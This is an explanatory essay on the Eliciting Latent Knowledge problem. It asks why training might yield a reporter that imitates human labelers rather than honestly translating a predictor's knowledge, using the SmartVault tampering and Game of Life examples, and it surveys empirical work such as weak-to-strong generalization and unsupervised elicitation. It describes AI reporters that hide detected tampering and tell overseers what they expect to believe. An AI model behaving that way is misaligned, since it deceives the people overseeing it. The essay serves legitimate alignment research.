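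Designers could also prevent the learned concept from depending on the AI's model of User2. Yudkowsky worried that the forbidden model would return indirectly, because the AI might learn a property of the object on the pedestal so complicated that it amounts to a description of what would fool User2. He still thought the problem didn't look impossible, and suggested capping the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI had learned it well enough.

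Christiano and colleagues think his discussion is about essentially the same counterexample as theirs. They differ from him mainly on which part of it is most productive to work on first.

### Is the pointer really short?

The argument is probably weakest where it uses the word "pointer", which makes the human simulator sound easy to specify. "What goes into the training set" is a short phrase in English, but the reporter has to find the pattern of numbers that represents it inside the predictor. If the predictor's concepts are so unlike ours that picking out the diamond takes thousands of bits, picking out the labeler's answer might take thousands too.

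The usual reply is that the simulator needs its pointer only once, while the translator needs something similar for every concept. Suppose each concept takes 100 bits to translate and the pointer takes 1,000. The translator is then shorter if the reporter uses fewer than ten concepts, and longer if it uses more. These figures are also invented, but they show why the argument is much stronger against a general question-answerer than against a reporter that only says whether the diamond is in the room.

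The advantage could disappear if there is only a single question. Christiano and colleagues mention that a network might have one neuron for whether there is a diamond and another for whether a human thinks there is. Pointing to either would take the same number of bits. They suggest that an investigator might tell the two apart by looking at how each connects to other neurons.

The predictor may also have no model of the labelers. The SmartVault's camera shows a room, and the people grading the answers are somewhere else. Forecasting the footage requires a model of robbers, who may be thinking about what the owner will notice, so the predictor could learn a crude model of the owner. But that is much less than it would need to predict how a particular person would answer a particular question. A predictor trained on a large amount of human writing is much more likely to have a model that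 can do this, and since it already outputs text, it also has a way to turn its model of a person into that person's words.

Nobody labels most of the situations in which the reporter will be used. In those cases an accurate world model predicts that nothing will go into the training set, so the simulator can't just read off a forecast. It has to work out what somebody *would* write if asked, and the pointer has to specify this imaginary situation as well as the person in it. This is easy for a language model, which continues text after questions all the time. It might be considerably harder for a model that forecasts real events from video.

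Training a reporter to match labels exactly puts honesty at a further disadvantage. If somebody asks why Alice left early, there may be hundreds of true answers, and the reporter has to choose the one the labeler chose, which seems to require predicting the labeler. An honest reporter would then need both the translation and the pointer, while the simulator would need only the pointer. One way to avoid this is to ask only questions with a fixed set of answers. Another is to stop training on exact matches. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative.

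These points make it doubtful that the pointer is short for every predictor. It is probably short for a model that has learned to predict human text and must answer questions on any subject. For a narrow model that forecasts footage and answers one question, the pointer could well be longer than the translation.

### Taking the model of people away

If the danger comes from the predictor already having a model of people, one could try to train a predictor without one. Christiano considered this in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. Designers would withhold information about people or the training process, so that predicting the labelers would be harder than answering honestly.

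He thought some information would leak out, and although a moderate amount might do no harm, he would be uncomfortable relying on that. He was also wary of any safety method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts hidden from a system that keeps getting more sophisticated. Finally, he thought a model that knows almost nothing about humans would be of little help with human affairs.

Christiano also tried to keep the model of people while removing the advantage it gives to imitation, by training an honest head and an imitating head together. Evan Hubinger worked on the idea with him and then wrote a follow-up, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which identified numerous problems with the approach and patches for some of them.

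By the end of 2021, Christiano and his colleagues at ARC had decided not to focus on the reporter reusing the predictor's model of people, though they noted that this had been his main example earlier that year. Preventing that reuse would not stop the reporter from building its own model. The labeled answers are evidence about how the labelers think, so even a predictor that had never encountered people would get some of the information needed to model them from the training meant to make it honest.

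## The case for imitation when the model's concepts are unlike ours

Christiano and colleagues argue that training could produce a human simulator even if the predictor's designers managed to keep it from learning anything about people. Unlike the pointer argument, which relied on what the predictor already knew about the labelers, the argument they came to prefer depends on how much the predictor's concepts differ from the labelers'. They compare the length of a complete model of a person's reasoning, written from scratch, with the length of a translation from the predictor's concepts into the person's.

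That comparison seems at first to favour honesty, since a translator can ignore most of how a person's concepts fit together. If so, designers could add a complexity penalty to the training loss, so that training minimises:

Loss(R) + λC(R)

Here C(R) is the complexity of the reporter R, and λ sets how heavily it counts. In their sample code, Christiano and colleagues measure complexity as the sum of the reporter's squared parameters. Early stopping (halting training before the parameters have moved far) and weight decay (shrinking them slightly at each step) have a similar effect. Since the two reporters have the same loss, training favors the simpler one.

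### Imitation has a roughly fixed length

A human simulator that starts from scratch has three parts: a model of how the person sees the world, a procedure for drawing conclusions from that model, and a way to extract the footage from the predictor. Together they may be very long, but nearly all of that length depends on the person, who stays the same when the predictor gets bigger.

The length of a direct translator also depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid bodies, the translator has to pick out the bodies that are people. If it represents the room as molecules, the translator also has to specify which arrangements of molecules make up a body. The predictor could represent the room at a still lower level, as atoms or fields. Each lower level plausibly makes the translator longer, and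 Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on its length.

If the translation keeps growing and the simulator doesn't, the translator eventually becomes longer. The complexity penalty then favours the human simulator, and increasing λ strengthens that effect. Restricting the reporter to a single question only delays this, because the translation of even one concept can grow.

### What a test case can prove

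Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training scheme. The breaker describes a possible predictor, along with a dishonest reporter that the scheme might produce from it. The builder can reply that the description contradicts itself, or that the scheme would produce the honest reporter. If neither reply works, the researchers discard the scheme, even if the predictor is unlikely.

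"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a pair of Bayes nets as its standard test case, one for the predictor and one for the person. A predictor that reasons with a Bayes net is logically consistent and physically possible, so under the rules of the game a scheme must work on it.

A complexity penalty does not ensure honesty if, for even one possible predictor, translating what the predictor knows is more complex than imitating human answers. Such a counterexample does not show how likely anyone is to build that predictor, or that every scheme fails. Even a scheme that handled every Bayes net might still fail on some other kind of model.

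The test case also has a philosophical gap. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't precisely specify what the translating functions should do, or even why we should expect such functions to exist. Roughly, both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, and a correct translation would map the predictor's net to reality and then to the person's net. They don't need a general theory of this to refute a scheme, because one case where the correct translation is clear is enough, and they built the test case to provide it.

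### A world made of cells

John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead. These rules produce varied behaviour. For example, the glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

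Christiano and colleagues construct an example in which the whole world is a grid of cells. The predictor has learned the rules and models individual cells. People see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain what they see with a short list of objects. One kind has size 4 and stays still, and another has size 5 and moves diagonally. They describe larger regions as "active" or "stable", and active regions occasionally turn into objects or emit them. People can use this theory to answer sensible questions. For example, if a diagonal mover is at (4, 10) at step 30, it will be at (5, 11) at step 34.

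The predictor considers many possible histories of the grid, discards the ones that don't match the observed counts, and assigns a probability P(*h*) to each remaining history *h*. Somebody then asks how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time. The translator calculates:

Σ P(*h*) × [the object's cell pattern is there in *h*]

The bracket equals 1 if the pattern is there and 0 if it isn't. The simulator calculates:

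Σ P(*h*) × P_person(the object is there | the counts in *h*)

The translator searches the cells for the object, while the simulator predicts which counts people would see and then what they would conclude from them.

A reporter has to store the cell pattern of every object to use the first formula, and the person's theory of how objects behave to use the second. Christiano and colleagues assume that everything else is short, then imagine the objects getting bigger. They say the length of a pattern grows in proportion to its number of cells, while the length of the person's theory grows more slowly. A person who can't see the cells may still think of a spaceship made of a million cells as something that "moves left at speed 2". So if the objects are big enough, the translator, which uses the first formula, could be longer than a reporter that uses the second.

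*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier and admittedly incomplete version of the example, shows what goes wrong if training produces a human simulator. The people in the example divide the world into gliders, unchanging "still life", and "soup", which changes unpredictably. They use a glider to find out whether a distant area is empty, and protect its path with thick walls of still life. But an adversary could build a soup that regulates its own cell counts so that it looks exactly like still life, and use it to get through the wall and knock the glider off course. A human simulator would report that the wall was intact, even though the predictor was tracking every cell of the soup.

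Neither version has people on the grid, so the predictor has no model of human psychology to reuse. The simulator's model of a person comes entirely from learning to answer the questions.

### An invented crossover

Some made-up numbers show how the two lengths could cross. Suppose there are five kinds of object and each fits in a square *n* cells wide. Listing the cells of one kind takes *n*² bits, so the translator's patterns take 5*n*² bits. Suppose the simulator needs 20,000 bits for the person's general theory and way of reasoning. It also needs four numbers for each kind of object, such as size and speed, at 2 log₂ *n* bits each, for a total of 20,000 + 40 log₂ *n* bits.

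| Width of an object, in cells | Translator, in bits | Simulator, in bits | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 20,063 | Translator |
| 30 | 4,500 | 20,196 | Translator |
| 64 | 20,480 | 20,240 | Simulator |
| 300 | 450,000 | 20,329 | Simulator |

The simulator becomes the shorter reporter once the objects are 64 cells wide. If the reporter answers questions about only one kind of object, the translator needs *n*² bits instead of 5*n*². The simulator needs about as many as before, so it doesn't become shorter until the objects are 143 cells wide. Asking narrower questions helps in this example, but the simulator is still shorter for larger objects.

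The numbers are arbitrary, but other numbers would give the same kind of result, because any steadily growing quantity eventually overtakes one that barely grows. Whether this matters for a real model depends on where the crossover is, and nobody has measured it. The result also assumes that a pattern's description gets longer as its area grows.

### Can a large pattern have a short description?

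The assumption is right for most patterns. There are 2^(*n*²) ways to fill a square *n* cells wide, and there are too few short descriptions for each pattern to have its own. Fewer than one pattern in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than a list of its cells.

But people name only a minority of patterns, the ones that hold together and turn up repeatedly, and these are often easy to describe. In *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, each number people see is the count for a square ten million cells wide, so listing the cells of a single square would take 10¹⁴ bits. A translator can instead identify a "still life" by checking whether the cells are the same one step later, and this rule is equally short for a square of any size. The check would also rule out the self-regulating soup, whose cells keep changing while their total stays the same.

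Specific objects can have short descriptions too. The rarest object in the example by Christiano and colleagues comes out of active regions on 0.1% of steps. Suppose a program runs the game from many random starts and lists the lasting patterns from most to least common. Only about a thousand kinds of object can be at least as common as that one, so its place on the list takes about ten bits to specify. The program needn't get longer as the objects get bigger, so the length of the shortest possible program for the translation might stop growing quite early.

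Christiano and colleagues consider a similar idea, in which the reporter stores a few facts about diamonds (they are rare, hard and sparkly, and come from the earth's mantle) instead of which arrangement of quarks is a diamond. It could then search the predictor for whatever fits those facts. This might take fewer bits than a human simulator, which needs everything a person believes about diamonds. But the search might find the human simulator, whose answers also fit the facts. The designers would have to limit the search to a set of functions that excludes it, and it isn't clear whether a suitable set exists. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a later approach that also avoids storing a list of cells. It finds structure inside a model by searching for the "reason" behind correlations in the model's output.

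These shortcuts replace storage with computation. Running the game until a particular large object appears could take longer than anyone can wait, and a network that has to answer in a fixed number of steps can't do it at all. The penalties designers use also don't measure the length of the shortest program. If a network recognises an object by comparing it with a stored template, a penalty on the size of its parameters will tend to grow with the template. So the assumption of linear growth is doubtful for ideal description length but more believable for an ordinary network under an ordinary penalty. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the objects could be big enough.

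### How different could the concepts be?

The example is a case of *ontology mismatch*, a difference between the concepts a model uses to represent the world and the concepts people use. Christiano and colleagues describe several kinds and find some more worrying than others.

The most familiar kind of mismatch comes from physics. People describe the world in terms of solid objects and liquids while the model represents it in terms of atoms, or people use today's particle physics while the model uses vibrating strings. The Game of Life example is of this kind. Christiano and colleagues think this picture is useful but not very likely to come true. If it did, they would expect the translation to be relatively easy to pick out, and people might learn the new physics through ordinary science anyway.

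A mismatch can also go the other way. An AI might predict society's future from alien principles about how ideas spread, without modeling what any individual wants or believes. One could derive predictions about individuals from those principles, and the AI should be good at predicting what individuals say. But a reporter asked what Alice believes would have no representation of her beliefs to look up, and deriving the answer might take many steps.

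*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) is most concerned with mismatches between a model's concepts and ours that are too messy to describe as higher-level or lower-level. A network might mix its beliefs about the world with habits about how to think, or work directly from a tangle of correlations with no hierarchy. The report says that some of the structure inside large language models is recognisable but quite a lot is not, and that models could possibly become harder to understand as they pass human abilities. It also treats the optimistic story as plausible, and raises only the suspicion that it might be "lacking in imagination".

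We can compare the lengths only for the kind of mismatch that the argument's proponents consider unlikely. For the messy kind, nobody can write down the translation, so nobody can measure its length in bits.

Wentworth and Lorell see ample evidence that the mismatch is small: people understand one another's words, and today's networks seem to contain a lot of structure that people can interpret. This is a good reason to expect short translations for many familiar concepts, but it is weaker evidence about the remaining structure, because researchers are much more likely to notice and report the parts they can interpret.

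Reading the network directly avoids the problem only in the easy case where a single neuron tracks the diamond. In hard cases, a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, and Christiano and colleagues think that in the worst case the translation would be more complex than the predictor itself. With an interpretation that complicated, investigators could easily invent the structure they hoped to find. They would then need a way to choose between rival interpretations, just as training has to select between rival reporters.

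### Why hiding people from the predictor would not be enough

If designers stop the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people, the human simulator gets longer, but only by a fixed amount. With the invented numbers, if the predictor contains a model of the person that the reporter can point to with 1,000 bits, the simulator is shorter once the objects are 15 cells wide. Blocking the reuse raises that threshold to 64 cells. This might help a lot in practice, but the simulator would still be shorter for a predictor with bigger objects.

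Designers would need to give honesty some advantage other than simplicity, such as speed, to stop a reporter from building its own model of a person. Christiano and colleagues think a simulator that borrows its model of a person behaves much like one that builds its own in most respects other than simplicity, so a remedy for the second should also handle the first. They also prefer the newer counterexample because it requires fewer assumptions and applies to models in any domain. They call the change of focus a small step forward.

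One could instead test whether the reporter contains a model of people. If having the reporter made it much easier to train a good predictor of human behaviour, that would suggest it contained such a model. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains why this test may fail. Training might produce an obfuscated human simulator, whose model of people is so scrambled that unscrambling it would be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. Such a reporter wouldn't help predict people, so the test couldn't distinguish it from a direct translator.

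The presence of people in the predictor's world might help the honest reporter. For example, designers could reward a reporter for containing information that helps to describe the predictor, and an honest reporter contains a lot of information about the predictor's concepts because it translates them. Christiano and colleagues are quite sceptical that the people inside the predictor would give the honest reporter an advantage. Both reporters fully describe how the person answers questions, so both help equally with that part of the predictor. The honest reporter's help in describing the rest of the predictor would still have to make up the difference in length between the two reporters.

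*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats the human simulator as one example of a wider failure, in which the reporter learns to do its own reasoning instead of drawing on the predictor's. Such a reporter need not model people at all. In the Game of Life, it might use a crude theory of moving objects that happens to work on the training questions. It would fail on harder questions for the same reason as the human simulator, and withholding information about people would not help.

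### Objections and replies

The physical world is finite, so the translation can't keep growing forever. Christiano and colleagues concede this, and also that the example with layers of physics isn't particularly realistic, but reply that other mismatches could also make translation complicated. A limit also helps only if the translation stops growing before the crossover. In the invented example, honesty is safe if no object can be more than 63 cells wide, but a limit of a million cells would not help.

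If "knowing" something means using it to predict well, then translating that knowledge may never take many more bits than the predictor and the person's model of the world combined. But even a translation one-thousandth the length of a trillion-bit predictor would be a billion bits long, which could easily exceed the length of a human simulator.

Real models aren't Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues argue that a scheme still shouldn't fail in such a tidy case. They also say they tried several other simple test cases, including systems that make logical deductions, and similar counterexamples applied to all of them. They expect a realistic predictor to use something like inference in a Bayes net at least some of the time. But they allow that the messiness of real models could change the size at which a method starts to fail. As a caricature, a method that works for Bayes nets with up to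 a billion parameters might work for a real network with up to a trillion, since most of the network's parameters wouldn't belong to a single unified model. This concession matters a lot to anyone who only wants to know whether a particular model will answer honestly.

The most important practical objection is that the worst case may never occur. Engineers design bridges for expected loads plus a margin, and nobody rejects a bridge because some conceivable load would break it. A penalty that produced honest reporters for every model anyone ever trained would be extremely valuable, but it would still fail the game's test if it didn't work on some conceivable model.

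Christiano replies in *My research methodology* that most ways of avoiding the worst failures, where models strategically deceive people and resist correction, depend on detailed facts about what networks learn and how this changes as they grow. He thinks it should be possible to avoid these failures whatever the facts turn out to be, so he looks for training methods where nobody can think of a plausible way for such a failure to happen. The engineers in the bridge example know roughly what traffic to expect, but nobody yet knows what concepts a much more capable predictor will have.

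Christiano and colleagues also give practical reasons for seeking a scheme that works in every case. They can test many schemes on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and they can study problems that today's models are too weak to show. If such a scheme exists, insisting on one also narrows the search.

These are better reasons for doing the research than for expecting imitation. Relying on the word "plausible" also reintroduces some of the empirical judgment that the method was meant to avoid. Christiano and colleagues dismiss reporters with arbitrary exceptions, and a sceptic could likewise dismiss a predictor whose concept of a diamond takes a billion bits to translate. But we have good reasons to expect training to avoid arbitrary exceptions, and much weaker ones to expect it to produce human concepts.

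Christiano and colleagues still see a use for complexity penalties despite the counterexample. If they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train several reporters under different combinations of penalties, some including complexity, and distrust any plan for which even one reporter flagged possible tampering.

The Alignment Research Center still wants methods that don't depend on how a network processes information internally, although its questions have changed. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The principle behind the plan is meant to hold for any architecture. One optional part is a tool for determining whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons", which is what the SmartVault's owner wanted to know about the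 footage.

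## Whether better labels would favour honest reporting

Both arguments for expecting imitation hold even if every label is correct. Real labels contain mistakes, which the human simulator reproduces, so training can favour the simulator even when honest reporting is the simpler solution. If a labeller overlooks a theft that the predictor has detected, training counts the direct translator's correct answer as an error.

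A labeler's mistake favours the human simulator only if the predictor has the right answer and the mistake is predictable, and many mistakes don't meet both conditions. When a labeler hits the wrong key at random, neither reporter can predict which labels will be wrong, so both incur about the same loss. When the tampering fools the predictor too, the direct translator gives the same wrong answer as the labeler and incurs no loss. Mistakes that favour the simulator should become more common as predictors improve, because a better predictor gets more things right that people get wrong. Christiano and colleagues say that avoiding the problem in some sense requires zero systematic error, since the human simulator could copy any such error.

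### How many mistakes cancel a head start

We can put a number on this by swapping the invented figures from the pointer argument. Say that the direct translator now takes 1,000 bits beyond the predictor and the human simulator takes 10,000, so honesty starts with a lead of 9,000 bits. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, and each reporter gives a probability of 99% to the answer it favours. The two reporters do equally well on correct labels. On a mistaken label that the simulator predicts, the simulator gave the label a probability of 0.99 and the translator gave it 0.01, so the translator falls behind by:

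log₂(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits

About 1,360 such mistakes cancel the lead. Ten more would favour the simulator by a factor of nearly 10²⁰.

Making 1,360 mistakes in a million labels is an error rate of about 1 in 740, which careful people might achieve. In a billion labels, it is about 1 in 740,000. The lead stays the same size as people add labels, so if they keep making the same kinds of mistakes, the mistakes accumulate and training eventually favours the simulator, however big the lead was.

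The problem is worse when the reporters are more confident. If both were 99.9999% sure of their answers, each mistake would penalise the translator by about 20 bits, and about 450 mistakes would be enough. If they were only 90% sure, it would take about 2,800.

The calculation treats training as if it followed a simplicity prior, which is roughly true at best. It also leaves out a compromise between the two reporters. Suppose most of the 1,360 mistakes happened because labelers kept overlooking one kind of tampering. A direct translator with an added rule, "ignore this kind of tampering", might take only a few hundred extra bits and would fit nearly all the labels. Training would then select it over both the pure translator and the full simulator. It would report most things honestly but be wrong about the tampering people tend to miss. If the mistakes had hundreds of unrelated causes, the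 translator would need many such rules, and at some point simulating the person would take fewer bits.

### Making mistakes rarer or cheaper

Christiano and colleagues expected label errors to be easier to fix than a bad inductive bias. Any scheme that favoured honesty with perfect labels would also tolerate a few mistakes, and they thought it made sense to find out how many before worrying about data quality. They still suggested several remedies for label errors.

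The simplest is the forgiving loss mentioned earlier, which penalises an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. If a labeler can't tell whether the robber touched the camera, neither answer is penalised, so mistakes are harmful only when a labeler is confident and wrong.

Probabilities are harder to grade this way. If the diamond turns out to be safe, an answer of 10% isn't clearly worse than an answer of 90%, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Christiano and colleagues would avoid this problem by drawing one definite version of events from the predictor, in which the diamond is either in the room or not, and asking about that.

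Christiano and colleagues would also train an AI critic to point out how the labeler might be wrong. A labeler who has doubts can decline to judge, which does no harm as long as enough confident judgments remain. To collect a billion labels without a mistake, people would need an error rate of around one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues don't think this level of confidence is extraordinary when somebody is pointing out your possible mistakes, and they think the critic's job should be fairly easy for a model that can predict both the truth and what the person will conclude. But a sufficiently sophisticated critic might be able to make people doubt anything. They hope to prevent this with methods such as debate, where AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, but then the quality of the labels depends on another alignment method working.

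It would also help if the reporter needed fewer labels. If 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, designers can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. But one way to learn from fewer labels is to let the reporter share more of the predictor's parameters, which could make it easier for the reporter to reuse the predictor's model of people. The honest reporter may also need many labels in the cases that matter most, where the translation is long.

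Finally, designers could focus on the few labels that determine whether the reporter becomes a translator or a simulator. They would need some confusing situations in which the two would answer differently, but they wouldn't need to know the right answers. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour elsewhere, could help identify the labels that most affect the reporter's answers in those situations. People could then recheck those labels or discard them. Rechecking seems safer, because an unusually informative correct label might look as influential as a mistake.

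All these remedies help only if training already favours honesty, because even perfect labels give the two reporters the same loss. For the losses to differ, the labels must be correct in cases where the person being simulated would be wrong.

### Let the trickster write the labels

One way to get such labels is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the episode. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer reaches the same wrong conclusion, while a direct translator reports the tampering as long as the predictor has noticed it.

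This rules out the original human simulator, but not a more thorough one that uses human concepts and knowledge to check for all hundred vulnerabilities. Drawing every conclusion that follows from what people know would take far too much computation, but this simulator only has to recognise the tricks that the predictor recognises, because the direct translator also gets the others wrong. If the predictor correctly forecasts normal-looking footage after an attack, it has presumably identified the vulnerability, so a reporter that reasons as well as the predictor can probably find it too. The thorough simulator then does as well as the translator on every label.

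This approach fails when the strong AI uses knowledge that no person has. For example, the AI might corrupt the camera's memory through a physical effect in its transistors, under conditions that look harmless to everyone. The operator could never have planned this attack, so the training set has no examples of it. The thorough simulator therefore reports that all is well.

### Teach the labelers more

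If the problem is that people don't know enough, AI systems could help them learn. Several proposals aim to do this safely by training the assistants only on tasks that people can keep breaking down until each piece is simple enough to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work, and that the assistants do science as well as they can and report the results honestly. The operator can then use the new knowledge to plan attacks that no unaided person would have thought of. A model that imitates human answers using only what people originally knew would mislabel these attacks.

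The difficulty is the amount of computation needed. Science improves human knowledge through changes that people understand, but gradient descent isn't limited to such changes, so there is no particular reason to expect the two to learn the same things with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily take much more computation to train.

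Since ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more resources than training the original system, the assistants may run out of resources before people understand as much as the predictor does. The approach would then fail if training produced a reporter that reasons as well as it can within the best theory people could reach with those resources. This reporter would agree with all the labels, but miss any tampering that depends on what the predictor knows beyond that theory. The problem would go away if people doing science could learn anything gradient descent can, with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues accept that somebody might show this, but they don't see how.

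### Search for a better theory and adopt it

*Imitative generalization* is meant to close this gap by searching for improvements to people's model of the world. The designers consider many possible changes to that model. They train an AI to predict how well a person, with AI help, would forecast the footage after adopting each change. Then they search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible. A person adopts the chosen change, uses it to operate the vault, and labels the results. If the search is as efficient as gradient descent, people should end up with a model about as good as the predictor's.

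Christiano and colleagues describe this as even more speculative than using AI assistants, and they give a counterexample that applies even if it works. Ideally, the search would add facts about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But because of ontology mismatch, the model with the best forecasts might not contain these concepts. A person using it could forecast the footage very well without knowing how to label the diamond's location. It would be worse if the model kept the word "diamond" but changed its meaning, because the person might not notice.

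Christiano and colleagues still see some hope. They imagine aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code and a computer that can run it. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but we could watch the simulation run and compare it with the world we know. The right correspondence between the two might "click into place" after a few years. If people could say exactly how they recognised it, they could train a reporter to meet the same standard. Nobody has managed to say this for an arbitrary model, so the designers still need a way to tell a correct reporter from one that only agrees with the labels.

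Each of these counterexamples requires a predictor further ahead of the labelers. A vault AI that knows only slightly more than its owner might never find an attack that the operator and the assistants had missed. Christiano and colleagues would use richer labels in practice. They think that combining deliberately tricky examples with better-informed labelers may have a good chance of catching many bad reporters. They would also hide some of the labeled data from the predictor, so that it could not be sure what the evaluators could detect.

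Richer labels may also make imitation more complicated, since a reporter has to simulate the operator and the assistants as well as the observer. But if the predictor contains a good model of the whole labeling process, the reporter can use a pointer to "what goes into the training set", which need not get longer when the process becomes more elaborate. Better labels do much less to discourage this kind of imitation, although it may need more computation to work out what an elaborate process would conclude.

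### Strong students with weak teachers

Whether models really copy their labelers' mistakes is partly an empirical question. The best-known early experiments come from OpenAI. In these, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the fallible person with a small language model. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave an estimate of the best it could do. Their measure of success was:

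Performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best − teacher)

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have if the teacher had made no mistakes. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of computing power.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | More than 20% with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | A loss that rewards confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and largest student |
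| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest teachers, and above 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before |
| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training on the text of the replies, without the preferences |

Students almost always did better than their teachers, which a pure imitator would not do, but they also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. On a yes-or-no task, a student that is always right agrees with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher is right. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their teachers noticeably more than that, which is possible only if they shared some of the teachers' errors.

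This also happened during training. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding that moment required the correct labels, which nobody would have for the questions that matter.

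The loss that rewards confidence works by changing what the student is trained to output. Instead of the teacher's label alone, the target becomes:

(1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

The weight α rises to 0.75 for the largest students, which lets a student keep its answer when it confidently disagrees with its teacher. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's answers matched the truth more closely than they matched the labels it had trained on. This is encouraging, but the method assumes that the student's confident answer is the honest one. If a model is confident about what a person would say, the same loss would strengthen that answer.

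Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, which is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to learn the mistakes. Burns and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the problem would also shrink as models grow when the teachers are people. Nobody had trained their students to predict a small language model's mistakes, but a model taught by people may already be very good at predicting its teachers' mistakes, because it has learned from huge amounts of human writing.

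They tested this by adding a sentence to each question that stated the teacher's answer and asked what the student thought, which made imitation trivial. A reporter might have similar access to the labeler's answer if the predictor had already computed what the labeler would say. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still helped on several tasks.

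Other tests varied the pattern of the mistakes while keeping their number the same. When the team flipped labels at random, students were much more accurate than the labels they learned from. When the team built a teacher whose answers the student could reproduce exactly, the student barely improved on it. When the team flipped the labels on the longest questions, students picked up those errors much faster than a small model's natural errors. It is therefore hard to predict from the error rate alone how much damage the errors will do.

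These results support the claim that predictable mistakes favour imitation, at least when imitation is easy enough. The test that included the teacher's answer in the question is extreme, because a real reporter would usually have to find or compute the labeler's answer. Most real cases probably fall between that test and the original experiments.

The experiments may also overstate how easily a student's knowledge can be elicited. Many of the tasks resemble things people discuss online, so the students had probably been trained on similar questions with good answers. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with image models trained without labels. They built a classifier on one of these models and trained it on labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so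 it recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and that higher figure. This is encouraging, but object categories are still human concepts, and AlexNet made errors for reasons quite unlike a person's.

Later theory fits the finding that students can train for too long. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors in classification tasks, and finds that the main limits come from the weak teacher and the training objective. It concludes that the teacher must generalise well and have well-calibrated confidence, and that the student shouldn't train so long that it overfits to the teacher's labels. When the output is a number, it proves that under certain assumptions the student beats the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. The theorem therefore guarantees no improvement for a student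 that imitates the teacher perfectly, because the two never disagree.

### Doing without labels

If mistaken labels teach a model to imitate people, one could try not using labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have the model label the questions itself and look for the set of labels that fits together best. They call the method Internal Coherence Maximization. If D is the set of questions *x* with their proposed labels *y*, the score is:

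U(D) = α × Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labeled questions) − number of contradictions

The first part is high when the model can easily guess each label from the others, which suggests that all the labels express a single idea. Labelling everything "true" would also score highly on this part, so the second part subtracts points for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct.

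There are too many possible sets of labels to check them all. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a question, assigns the label the model rates most likely based on the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score goes up, and occasionally if the score goes down, though less often as the search goes on. Finally, the team fine-tunes the model on the resulting labels.

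This matched training on correct labels at checking solutions to school mathematics problems and at judging claims about common misconceptions. It did better than training on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues write that they found the results suspiciously good, so they removed the correct labels from the files and reran the experiment. They add that one member of the team reproduced the findings on another model with separate code.

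Two of the tasks help show whether a model is imitating people, because human opinion differs from the truth in them. One consists of questions about misconceptions, on which a model that repeated popular beliefs would do badly. In the other, the model had to guess which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model trained without labels was right about 80% of the time, the same as with correct labels, so it can't have been imitating those annotators.

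The method also worked on a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used it to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's replies during training. They then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

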